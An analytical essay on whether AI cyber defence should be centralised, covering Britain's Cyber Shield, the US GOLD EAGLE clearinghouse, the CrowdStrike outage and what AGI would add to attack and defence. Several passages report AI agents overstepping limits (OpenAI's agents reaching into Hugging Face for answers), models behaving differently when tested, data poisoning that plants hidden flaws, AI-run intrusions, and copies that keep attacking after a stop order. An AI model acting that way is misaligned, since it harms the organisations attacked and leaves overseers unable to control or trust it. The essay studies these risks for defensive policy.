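A shared defender can notice patterns that no single victim could. Suppose an ordinary internet address has a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off an alarm at any given organisation on any given day. A hospital that sees one such alarm among 10,000 false ones learns almost nothing. A defender watching 1,000 organisations would expect about one alarm a day from that address. If the alarms are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is about one in nine million, so an address that sets off that many deserves attention. Even if the defender checked a million addresses a day, this test would produce a false alarm only about once every nine days.

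A faulty update to a popular program can set off the same alarm everywhere it is installed, so real alarms are not fully independent. Attackers can also use a new address for each victim, but a shared defender could still compare their tools and the order in which they use them.

A central defender could also protect everyone with one action. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread by itself between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. The difference came from a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry if a certain web address existed. When the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address, he protected people he had never been in contact with.

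Sharing also saves money and skilled labour. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same 100 open-source components, and a thorough AI scan of one component costs $1,000. If every organisation scanned all the components itself, the scans would cost $100 million, compared with $100,000 for scanning each component once and sharing the results. Some of the repeated scans would find something new, but surely not enough to justify spending a thousand times as much.

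People who can deal with a serious intrusion are even scarcer. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that around 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Few hospitals could hire a team to match a foreign intelligence service, and a clinic with no security staff gains little from being free to run its own defence.

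### Cyber Shield

Cyber Shield is a project of the NCSC and the British science ministry. In May 2026, GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, hoped to have it running within five years, according to The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026). The NCSC's more detailed plan, published in July, gave no timeline.

The plan pairs "red" agents, which look for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend against attacks. Agents in different organisations would share information about the threats they find. The system would also scan British networks from outside and block known malicious websites across the country. Automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions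 need significant research progress.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November the government had allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply a platform and information about threats. Security companies and open-source developers will build the agents, which will run inside individual organisations. Despite its name, Cyber Shield is therefore closer to a network of local defenders than to a single central defender.

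It is less clear who would command those agents in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes agents that could either run national operations on behalf of the UK or work under the authority of individual organisations, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes national operations under the control of individual organisations. The government might be able to disconnect a hospital's record system against the hospital's wishes under the first description, but could only ask the hospital to do so under the second. Who has command matters more than where the software runs, and the NCSC should settle it before hospitals install anything.

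In a month-long pilot described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, nine public bodies used frontier models to search their published code and made 407 findings. The models cost £13,000 to use, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. One flaw would have let any outsider post a specially written comment to run commands on a machine that helped build an important government service. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

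The pilot was partly centralised. A coordinating team provided access to the models, and each department built its own tools around them. One department chained together six agents, each challenging the one before it, and a member of staff then checked every line. Another gave the results of ordinary scanners to a model, which looked for ways to combine small flaws into an attack. Every week the teams compared results and copied what worked. Some of the 407 findings were already known, and other defences made some of them harmless, so the £32 figure makes the pilot look more cost-effective than it was. Even so, most public bodies could afford to repeat it, provided they have people to check the results.

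Martin reports that Project DROMOS, a four-week trial that the government extended to its live systems, found hundreds of possible security problems. Martin also reports a related plan for a £70 million centre that would use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

Outside specialists mostly like the idea of Cyber Shield but doubt it can be delivered. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep most organisations from defending themselves at machine speed. SecurityWeek replied that those problems already have solutions, even if organisations have not fully adopted them, and that Cyber Shield is for future attacks that have no solution yet. The reply is fair, but faster detection won't speed up patching of the hospital's scanners.

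The NCSC plans to start with government and critical sectors, so the weakest organisations will not come first. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* lists healthcare among the sectors, so a large hospital might get early protection, but a small clinic probably would not. *CYBERUK 2026*, a commentary on Britain's wider cyber policy, warns that the country could come to depend on a few large firms and AI developers while shutting out smaller suppliers.

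### GOLD EAGLE

GOLD EAGLE centralises only information about vulnerabilities. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the government launched it in July. AI developers and infrastructure companies can voluntarily report the flaws they find to this clearinghouse. It checks the reports, removes duplicates, decides which are most urgent and passes them to the software's makers through a disclosure platform that Carnegie Mellon University already ran. The clearinghouse does not replace existing disclosure programmes or the reporting of actual attacks, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein.

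At the launch, the White House (2026) said GOLD EAGLE had already begun to take in reports, rank them and coordinate checks. Getting patches to companies faster and on a large scale was still mainly an aim. According to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*, nothing in the announcement suggested that the government could force a company to fix a flaw.

Removing duplicate reports is useful because a malfunctioning AI system can submit the same flaw over and over, as one did in the 2025 DARPA contest, and a volunteer maintainer who received every copy might reasonably stop reading. But a clearinghouse sends its reports to the same overworked maintainers as everyone else. Luta Security, a consultancy that helps organisations handle reports of flaws, says a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to process reports is like "an organism without a digestive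 system". Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first. They are probably about right, since maintainers were fixing flaws much more slowly than AI was finding them, according to Project Glasswing's figures.

The scheme also needs companies to report their weaknesses. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* presents the scheme's success as dependent on their trust, but they have reasons to hesitate. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a lawyer who warned that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share some kinds of security information, but as of early September it was due to expire at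 the end of the month unless Congress renewed it.

A central list of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to a thief. The Next Web notes that the White House did not explain how it would protect such data. The Pentagon helps to manage the programme and carries out cyber attacks as well as defending against them, so a company might fear that the government would keep a flaw secret to use in its own attacks.

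### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a security product caused one of the largest computer failures in history. The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs deep inside the operating system and watches for intrusions. CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to customers' Windows machines. One rule required Falcon to examine a twenty-first value, but Falcon supplied only twenty. Falcon then tried to read memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again at every restart.

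CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the fault had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations that ran important services.

The harm spread automatically, but staff had to do much of the repair by hand. A machine that could not start could not download a correction, so they had to start it in a special mode and delete the file. At fifteen minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take one person more than 1,000 years of working time. Nearly all were running again after about ten days. Any central defender that can change machines carries the same risk, because a bad change can destroy the channel the defender needs to correct it.

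Daniel Geer and six other security specialists, including Bruce Schneier, had described the underlying problem two decades earlier in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003). They were writing about Microsoft, whose operating system ran on most of the world's computers. They argued that if most machines have the same flaw, a program that can break into one can break into most of the others, and each infected machine then helps to attack the rest. They called this a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. They did not expect the market to correct it, because Microsoft's products were so closely tied together that customers found it hard to leave. They proposed, among other measures, that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

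A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that had Microsoft as a client. Neither fact affects the argument. WannaCry later spread much as the paper had predicted, through the most common method of sharing files on a network. The CrowdStrike outage showed that shared security software can also cause this kind of failure, even without an attacker.

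Attackers can also exploit such a channel. In 2020, Russian spies hid malware in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

The main objection to Geer and his colleagues is that variety costs money. A hospital with two operating systems must install two sets of patches and employ staff who understand both. An intruder who needs only one way in can also look for flaws in either. This is a good objection to variety *within* a small organisation, but a much weaker one to variety *between* organisations. If one hospital uses Falcon and its neighbour uses a rival product, neither has to maintain both, and one of them will probably still be working after the next faulty update.

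### A thousand organisations

The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 organisations share one defender, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them. Alternatively, each has its own defender, which is worse and fails with a chance of 2% a year, independently of the others. The expected number of failures each year is

shared: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

separate: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

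By this measure the shared defender is twice as good, but it is much more likely to allow a very large number of failures in one year. With separate defenders, there would be between 12 and 28 failures in about 19 years out of 20, and the chance of more than 100 in one year is almost zero. With the shared defender, there would be no failures in 99 years out of 100, on average, and 1,000 in the other. The chance of more than 100 is therefore 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade.

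The better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can take its patients elsewhere and outside specialists can help rebuild the systems. If every hospital's systems fail at once, patients have nowhere else to go and no specialists are free to help. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so doubling the failures quadruples the harm. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000 units, with the shared defender and about 420 with separate defenders. In this example, separate defenders lead to less expected harm whenever doubling the failures multiplies the harm by more than about 2.3.

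No individual hospital has much reason to take this into account. Its own chance of failure is 1% with the shared defender and 2% without, so it will sensibly choose the shared one. If every hospital does the same, the country ends up with a risk that none of them would have chosen for it. A regulator may therefore have to look at how many hospitals depend on one supplier.

The 1% may also be too low. An attacker who defeats the shared defender gets 1,000 victims for the work of one, and so has reason to try much harder.

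### Separate defenders with the same model

The separate defenders look safe only because they fail independently. Suppose all 1,000 organisations run their own defenders, with their own staff and settings, but build them on the same AI model. Each defender still has a 2% chance of failing in a year, but there is now a 1% chance that every defender fails together because someone finds a way to deceive the model or a new version contains a serious fault. The remaining 1% or so comes from local, independent failures.

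The expected number of failures is still 20, but the chance of more than 100 is back to 1%. The organisations therefore face the same risk of disaster as they would with a shared defender, and twice as many failures on average.

Using several models makes it less likely that most organisations fail together, but it doesn't rule out large failures. Suppose five models each serve 200 organisations, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of failing for all its users. At least 200 organisations would then fail in about one year out of every 20, while a year in which most of the 1,000 fail would be extremely unlikely.

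| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance of more than 100 | Chance of more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared defender | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Separate defenders, fully independent | 20 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Separate defenders, all on one model | 20 | 1% | 1% |
| Separate defenders, on five models | 20 | 5% | 0.001% |

A country that could cope with 200 failed organisations but not with 1,000 should prefer five models to one.

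Separately built systems can depend on the same few suppliers without anyone planning it. The seven finalists in the 2025 DARPA contest relied mostly on models from the same two companies, and all seven missed the same two flaws in curl.

Models from different companies may share weaknesses too, since they learn from much of the same public text. SecDev's *Too Big to Secure* cites an Anthropic finding that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden flaw, whatever its size, in tests on models with up to several billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An attacker could put such documents on the open web and wait for several developers to collect them. Nobody knows how often this would work on the much larger models of 2026, but the 0.001% in the last row of the table is probably too optimistic because it depends on this never working.

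### Reasons for local control

Local staff have knowledge that a distant system lacks, such as which odd-looking server keeps the laboratory running. Claroty, which sells protection for industrial and medical equipment, expects GOLD EAGLE to reduce duplicate and trivial reports but not to replace each organisation's understanding of which machines matter most. Claroty has a commercial interest in this view because it sells tools that provide such understanding, but the point is sound. A flaw that a national clearinghouse ranks as minor may be a hospital's most urgent problem if it is on the machine that controls the oxygen supply.

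Some decisions are also not technical. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works, while the hospital's defender needs permission to take the record system offline for an hour. Whoever gives that permission has to weigh the risk of an intrusion against the risk of leaving the wards without records. A central defender could calculate both risks without having the right to make that decision.

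Privacy is another reason. To recognise an intruder, a defender may need to read logins, e-mails and the names of the files people open, which in a hospital can reveal who has which illness. The British pilot largely avoided this problem by examining only code that was already public, so departments could share the code with outside AI companies with little extra review. Its second phase will include private code, and monitoring live networks would raise much harder privacy questions.

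A national defence that relies on a foreign supplier could stop working on another government's orders. In 2026, organisations temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model after a US government order, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered Cyber Shield initiative for UK cyber defence*. An open-weight model avoids this risk because nobody can withdraw a copy that a defender has already downloaded. Hugging Face relied on one in July when hosted models refused to help. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a British hospital might worry that they contain hidden flaws.

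SecDev contrasts America's huge shared AI services with China's preference for smaller systems under local control, and argues that the Chinese approach limits how far a failure can spread. That is true where each system is separate, but avoiding foreign suppliers doesn't make systems separate. A government could put every hospital in the country on one home-grown defender, and the hospitals would still fail together.

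The last reason is that a defender able to inspect and change machines in hospitals, newspapers, courts and political parties could also spy on them or shut them down. In Britain, the NCSC's parent agency collects intelligence as well as protecting networks. Citizens might trust that agency with such access today and still object to every future government inheriting it.

### Sharing warnings, keeping control

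Many of the benefits of a central defender come from sharing information, which does not require central control. If one hospital sends out the fingerprint of a malicious file and the address it came from, a thousand others can block both, and no patient records have to leave the hospital. In TechFinitive's *The AI reality check*, the security chief Richard Holland expects collective defence to depend on pooling records of activity, while people still decide which risks to accept and which systems should trust one another.

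This arrangement is weakest where the recipient cannot act, such as a clinic with nobody on duty when a warning arrives at two in the morning. Such a clinic could authorise an outside defender in advance to take certain steps on its behalf, and could withdraw that authority later. This is still centralised deployment, but it is limited to organisations that need it and actions they have agreed to.

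Using several models may reduce quality less than one would expect, at least for some tasks. The UK Government pilot found that many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well at scanning code when people had designed the surrounding tools properly. If so, a national programme could require that no single model serve more than, say, a third of hospitals, much as Geer and his colleagues wanted to limit the share of any one operating system. The loss in quality might be greater for tasks such as responding to a live intruder, which the pilot did not test.

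Limits on automatic action can reduce the damage from failures like CrowdStrike's. Suppose a shared defender sends each change to 10 of its 1,000 organisations, then to another 100 two hours later, and to the remaining 890 two hours after that. A change that crashed machines immediately would reach only 10 organisations. The last group would wait four hours for protection, which is usually acceptable, since even the quickest AI-built attack on Firefox that autumn took 12 hours to develop. Waiting would do more harm if an attack were already under way, and these delays are too short to catch a fault that takes a week to appear.

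It also makes sense to treat reversible and irreversible actions differently. A defender could block a suspicious website or lock the billing clerk's account without asking, since someone can undo either in a minute. Deleting files or disconnecting the record system should require approval from a person at the hospital. Even blocking needs some care at national scale, because a wrong blocklist entry could cut every hospital off from a laboratory's results at once.

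Governments already recommend this kind of caution. In joint guidance, the NSA and its British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts advise organisations to introduce AI agents in small steps, make someone accountable for them and keep people overseeing their work. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on AI agents covers harm from the agents' own behaviour as well as attacks against them. Because an intruder can act faster than a committee can decide, the people overseeing an AI defender need to set most of its rules before an attack begins.

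### An AGI with authority over many networks

Falcon did relatively few things, so it could fail in relatively few ways. An AGI that defended 1,000 hospitals would have to read their records, change their settings, lock accounts and install software, as their administrators do. An intruder spends most of an attack trying to get those powers at one hospital, but the defender would have them at every hospital from the start. Anyone who stole its credentials or deceived it with a false message could skip privilege escalation and lateral movement.

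The defender might also cause harm that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If told to keep intruders out of a hospital's systems whatever the consequences, it might lock out the night staff. Such mistakes could be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which caused blue screens on millions of computers and was withdrawn after 78 minutes. A system as capable as a skilled administrator could give a convincing reason for a wrong decision, and then nobody would reverse it that quickly.

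Evidence that a shared defender is reliable would be hard to collect. To be 95% confident that it has less than a 1% chance of failing in a year, one would need about 300 years without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05. Tests can replace some of that experience, but a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A thousand independent defenders would provide a thousand years of experience every year, but copies of one AGI would not be independent.

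An AGI would weaken one of the best arguments for centralising defence. Hospitals share defenders partly because skilled people are scarce, but an AGI's skill could be copied. If a clinic could run a copy as good as a national team, it could get expert protection without handing control to that team. The cost of computing might still push small organisations towards a shared service. The other great advantage of a central defender is that it sees attacks on many victims, but separate copies would only need to exchange warnings to gain the same advantage.

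If each hospital had authority over its own copy, it could turn off a defender that began to behave strangely without asking anyone else's permission. A person who seized control of one copy would also not automatically control the rest, though the copies' judgement would still not be independent. To turn off its copy safely, a hospital would need a switch that does not depend on the AGI's cooperation, and staff who can still run the network without the AGI.

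## Narrow tools, present models and a fully general system compared

An AGI would add much more to some parts of attack and defence than to others, because the agents of late 2026 already do several of them well. The table uses the earlier example of the hospital with 2,000 computers. The third column gives the evidence about present agents and whether it comes from a test or from real networks and software. The last column is all inference, because there is no agreed AGI to observe.

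| Work | Narrow tool | Agents of late 2026 (evidence) | What an AGI would add (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Lists exposed machines | Real: researched targets for spies | Working out who can authorise what |
| Getting in | Sends everyone the same message | Real: used a zero-day within minutes | Combining conversation with technical work |
| Gaining privileges | Tries known exploits | Real: took full control of servers | Mainly reliability |
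| Lateral movement | Repeats one method on each machine | Real: spread to three servers in 13 minutes | Knowing what each machine is for |
| Theft or disruption | Copies or encrypts everything | Real: picked out useful records. Test: reached industrial controls | Choosing the harm that suits the victim |
| Finding flaws | Reports recorded flaws | Real: found thousands of new ones | Redesigning the system that keeps producing them |
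| Patching | Installs the maker's patch | Test: wrote mostly correct patches | Proving that a repair is right |
| Detection | Scores single events | Real: connected several weak signals | Knowing the hospital's routines |
| Response | Blocks by fixed rules | Real: sorted a long log while staff shut services down | Weighing the intrusion against patients' needs |
| Recovery | Restores a backup | Little public evidence | Planning the whole rebuild |

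An AGI would probably make the least difference in gaining privileges, where present models are already strong, and the most in lateral movement, detection and response, which depend on how a particular hospital works.

### Unfamiliar systems

Some writing about AGI attackers is based on little evidence. InformIT's *The Opportunities and Risks Related to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in Cybersecurity* considers attacks on energy grids and healthcare networks, but bases its analysis on BlackMamba, a demonstration program that records keystrokes. Attacks from the autumn of 2026 are better evidence.

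In one attack, intruders broke into an internet service provider that ran a custom-built program for its subscriber data. They were querying subscribers' records about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). They used the program's settings to find connected servers that accepted uploads, and put webshells on three of them within 13 minutes. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruders built a relay through another machine. Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, a penetration-testing framework, but could not tell which steps the AI took and which the operator took.

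Amazon had better evidence about an attack on universities in East Asia, because the attacker had left the control panel of the Cairn framework open to the internet. The operator supplied addresses and a goal, and the agents chose the methods. They found a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to label medical scans. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents were writing files to the server after about 11 minutes and took full control of it in a later session.

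The same agents also wasted a lot of time. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes a failed attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours. In another attempt, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of credentials for 80 real usernames, about 375 each. A skilled intruder would probably have given up sooner, because guessing passwords on that scale is slow and easy to notice.

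Present agents can therefore learn an undocumented system as they work on it, at least when it is a web program or server of a familiar kind. An AGI would be better at two things these agents already do, judging which approach is worth the time and understanding what machines are for. In the hospital, it might work out from an old invoice and the traffic at shift changes that one of the laboratory's two odd servers sends blood results to the wards.

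### Deception and patience

Spies have used AI both to write deceptive e-mails and to move through networks, but a single system that did both could use each task to help with the other. Suppose the billing clerk replies that the link won't open on her ward terminal. A phishing kit would ignore the reply, but an AGI would learn from it what kind of terminal she uses and keep her talking while it looked for a flaw in that terminal.

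The same combination would help after the break-in. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because studying each victim cost too much. An agent that can read a victim's documents, images and recordings removes most of that cost. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a single attacker also collected data from organisations in three countries. This is some evidence that one person can steal cheaply from many places at once, but it is not yet evidence of extortion designed for each victim.

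The ability to stay hidden for months has the least evidence behind it. Systems like exploit_agent leave many traces, but the Italian government warns in a bulletin that each action by such agents can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to examine the order, origin and volume of many actions together. The bulletin appears in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

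A small improvement in stealth would matter a lot over months. If the hospital has a 1% chance of noticing an intruder each day, the intruder's chance of going unnoticed for 180 days is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. At 0.1% a day, it is about 84%. An AGI could lower its daily risk by doing very little on most days, which would also take few resources. It would need to keep a plan consistent for months and notice when the hospital changed something. The known cases are a biased sample, because investigators study the attacks they catch, and quieter intruders may still be undetected.

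### Industrial equipment

Computers control the hospital's oxygen supply, ventilation and scanners, so an intruder could harm patients without touching their records. Present agents have shown some skill at attacking such equipment in simulation. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

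Evidence from real sites is weaker. Switzerland confirmed in November that attackers using AI agents had broken into two operators of critical infrastructure without causing major disruption. It is unclear from the Swiss account how far the agents got, which matters because access to a water company's office network, for example, does not give an intruder control of its pumps. Britain's NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

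An AGI could read the manuals and understand how the oxygen plant should behave. It would have more trouble learning how this particular plant behaves, with its worn valve and undocumented repair, because a practice attack could reveal the intruder. James Fearon makes a similar argument about nuclear forces in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that AGI could make a disarming first strike reliable, partly because nobody could test one in the real world and the defender could use decoys and disconnected systems. A hospital is far easier to attack than a nuclear force, but a mechanical safety valve that takes no commands from a computer protects the hospital in much the same way as those disconnected systems.

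### Many expert copies

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people. He wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence. AI agents already work in groups. About 700 took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a framework that uses 44.

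*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running one agent continuously for a month costs about $5,940 on a leading model and $119 on a mixture of cheaper models. At these prices, a million copies would cost about $5.9 billion a month on the leading model, or $119 million on the cheaper mixture. A state could afford $119 million a month, but few criminals could. A thousand copies on the cheaper mixture would cost only $119,000 a month.

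Spending more on each attempt also has diminishing returns. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose log-linearly with compute, so each tenfold increase in budget added roughly the same amount of progress. AISI saw no plateau, so a rich attacker can keep buying progress, but at a rapidly rising price.

Copies also can't shorten work that has to wait for something else. Suppose replacing the hospital's record system takes 1,000 hours of design and 200 hours of trials on the wards. If 1,000 copies divide the design perfectly, the total falls from 1,200 hours to 201, so the project goes only about six times as fast.

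### Software proved correct

The largest addition to defence might be software that needs far fewer patches. The flaw in MONAI Label let an outsider choose a file name that made the program write outside its storage folder. A tester can try thousands of names and still miss the harmful one, but a mathematical proof can establish that every file stays in the folder whatever its name.

Programmers have proved that some small, important programs meet their specifications. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools for it. At the same rate, Wireshark's 4.9 million lines would take more than 11,000 person-years, which explains why most software has no such proof.

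AI could greatly reduce the work of proving software correct, since models have already written long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. But software is harder to specify than a theorem. A proof covers only the properties somebody has stated, and nobody has written down everything a hospital's record system should do. By default, MONAI Label lets anyone who can reach it use it without logging in. If its designers had listed open access as intended behaviour, a proof would have confirmed that the software behaved as intended. A proof about the login server would also not have stopped the clerk from typing her password into a copy of it.

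An AGI could also redesign the network so that a stolen password mattered less. The hospital's attackers needed a maintenance program that ran with an administrator's rights on the clerk's computer. Redesigning the maintenance system to work without any such program would close that route entirely, while a patch would fix only one flaw in the program. A good human engineer could plan this too, but an AGI would make it affordable for hospitals that can't hire one, and could work through the hundreds of old programs that depend on the current system.

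Detection would benefit in a similar way. Google Cloud is previewing an agent that turns reports of new attacks into detection rules for a customer's systems. An AGI could go further and check each alarm a second time against sources such as the staff rota, which narrow tools cannot do. An intruder who knew about the check might falsify the rota, so the AGI would have to decide which records to trust.

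### Limits that intelligence does not remove

An AGI could not feasibly find a random 128-bit key by trying every possible value. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them, and trying a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. It would instead look for a copy of the key or for someone to trick. But if the only copy of the hospital's backups is on disconnected disks in a locked room, an intruder on the network cannot delete them without help from a person in the building.

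Lack of information also limits defenders. If the hospital kept no record of logins in March, no later analysis can establish who logged in that month. Keeping better records from now on would help only with future investigations.

Old equipment limits defence more than attack. An AGI could write a patch for a ten-year-old scanner, but the manufacturer would still have to approve it, and the machine may have no room for new software. The AGI could instead filter the scanner's traffic through a separate device, but a competent engineer can already do that. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and replacing that technology takes money as well as skill.

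MONAI Label shows how slow the human steps after writing a fix can be, even for new code. Its maintainers merged a fix on 19 October, but a month later there was still no fixed version to install, and the newest release dated from 2024.

An AGI would not remove the need for testing and downtime either. A model can predict whether a change will crash the record system, but a cautious hospital will still try it on a quiet ward first. Somebody also has to accept responsibility if the change harms a patient. Even Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI in security, call delegated decision-making "out of scope in real-world incident response". Greater intelligence would not give an AGI the authority to make more decisions, though a hospital could choose to delegate them.

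### NotPetya, and attacks that escape

An attack can get out of control without a general system behind it. In June 2017 the program NotPetya entered Ukrainian organisations through an update to MeDoc, a popular tax program, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. It spread by itself using a leaked exploit that may have come from the NSA. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but Fortune (2018) explains that it essentially destroyed its victims' data.

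About 80% of the systems affected by NotPetya were in Ukraine. The rest belonged to organisations around the world, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and Russia's largest oil producer, Rosneft. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, according to EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023). Researchers found a way to protect individual machines in advance, but they found nothing like the web address that had stopped WannaCry everywhere a month earlier.

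Such a program is hard to confine because a small difference in its rate of spread can greatly change how many organisations it reaches. If each infected organisation passes it to 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts in one organisation will reach about ten (1 / (1 − 0.9)) before it dies out. If the average is 1.1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of victims. The program's builder would have to estimate this average in advance for networks nobody has mapped.

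An AGI could check who owned each machine and leave bystanders alone, which NotPetya did not do. It might also decide that a foreign supplier was a legitimate route to the target, much as OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold their answers. A general system would therefore be less likely to spread indiscriminately, but more likely to spread for reasons its owner had not foreseen.

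An attack gets harder to call off as more copies of the AI take part. If 1,000 copies each have a 99% chance of receiving and obeying an order to stop, about ten will carry on, and any of them may hold notes from all the others. Copies running open-weight models on stolen servers are the hardest to stop, because no provider can cut them off and the attacker may lose contact with them as soon as the victim blocks a connection.

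### Mistaken blame and fast retaliation

Investigators often identify attackers by their habits. Amazon linked the university attacks to China with moderate confidence because of prompts in Simplified Chinese, clocks set to China Standard Time and the choice of targets. It did not establish that a government was behind them. An AGI could imitate another group's language, working hours and tools more consistently than most people can.

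When attackers often forge a clue, it becomes weaker evidence even if nobody proves that a particular instance was forged. Suppose investigators start with a 50% probability that country A is responsible for an attack. Comments in A's language appear in 80% of A's attacks and 5% of everyone else's. Finding such comments raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. If forgery by other attackers increases that 5% to 40%, the same discovery raises the probability only to 67%.

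In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller finds that when states try to deter attacks on AGI projects, threats of punishment work poorly against covert ones. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, so a mistaken belief can be as dangerous as a real capability. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

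Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya, pointing out that Russian computers had been infected too. The United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The delay gave officials time to compare evidence with allies and choose a response. A system that retaliated within minutes would have to act on the evidence available by then.

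An automatic counter-attack might also hit the wrong machine. The intruders at the internet provider sent their traffic through a relay on one of the victim's own servers. If attackers used the hospital as a relay, an automatic counter-attack could disable the hospital. Suppose a national system retaliated against 1,000 serious attacks a year and named the wrong country in 1% of them. It would make ten strikes a year on innocent countries or their citizens, and some of those countries might have automatic systems of their own. A mistaken counter-attack is harder to undo than a mistaken block, so retaliation should wait for human approval, even if the delay lets some attackers escape punishment.

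### "Cybersecurity superintelligence"

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose a goal that is narrower than AGI but more demanding within cybersecurity. They define cybersecurity superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans across virtually all security disciplines and industries, under real conditions such as incomplete information and opponents who adapt. The definition is useful because a system could meet it and be very dangerous while lacking unrelated skills, such as writing a good novel. However, it barely covers tasks such as deceiving a clerk or deciding when a hospital ward can spare its computers.

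The paper claims to document "the emergence of such capability" in three steps. In the first, a language model advised a person who carried out the work. In the second, a system called CAI carried out the work on its own and won a $50,000 contest by capturing 41 of 45 flags. The third adds game theory. A model maps possible attack routes, an algorithm calculates the best strategies for attacker and defender, and the result goes back to the model as advice. Across 44 tests on simulated networks, this advice raised the success rate from 20% to 42.9%.

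That is a worthwhile improvement, but the system still failed in more than half the tests with the advice, so it is not clearly better than the best people. In contests between attacking and defending agents, the improved system beat other AI systems by two to one, but these contests did not compare it with human experts either.

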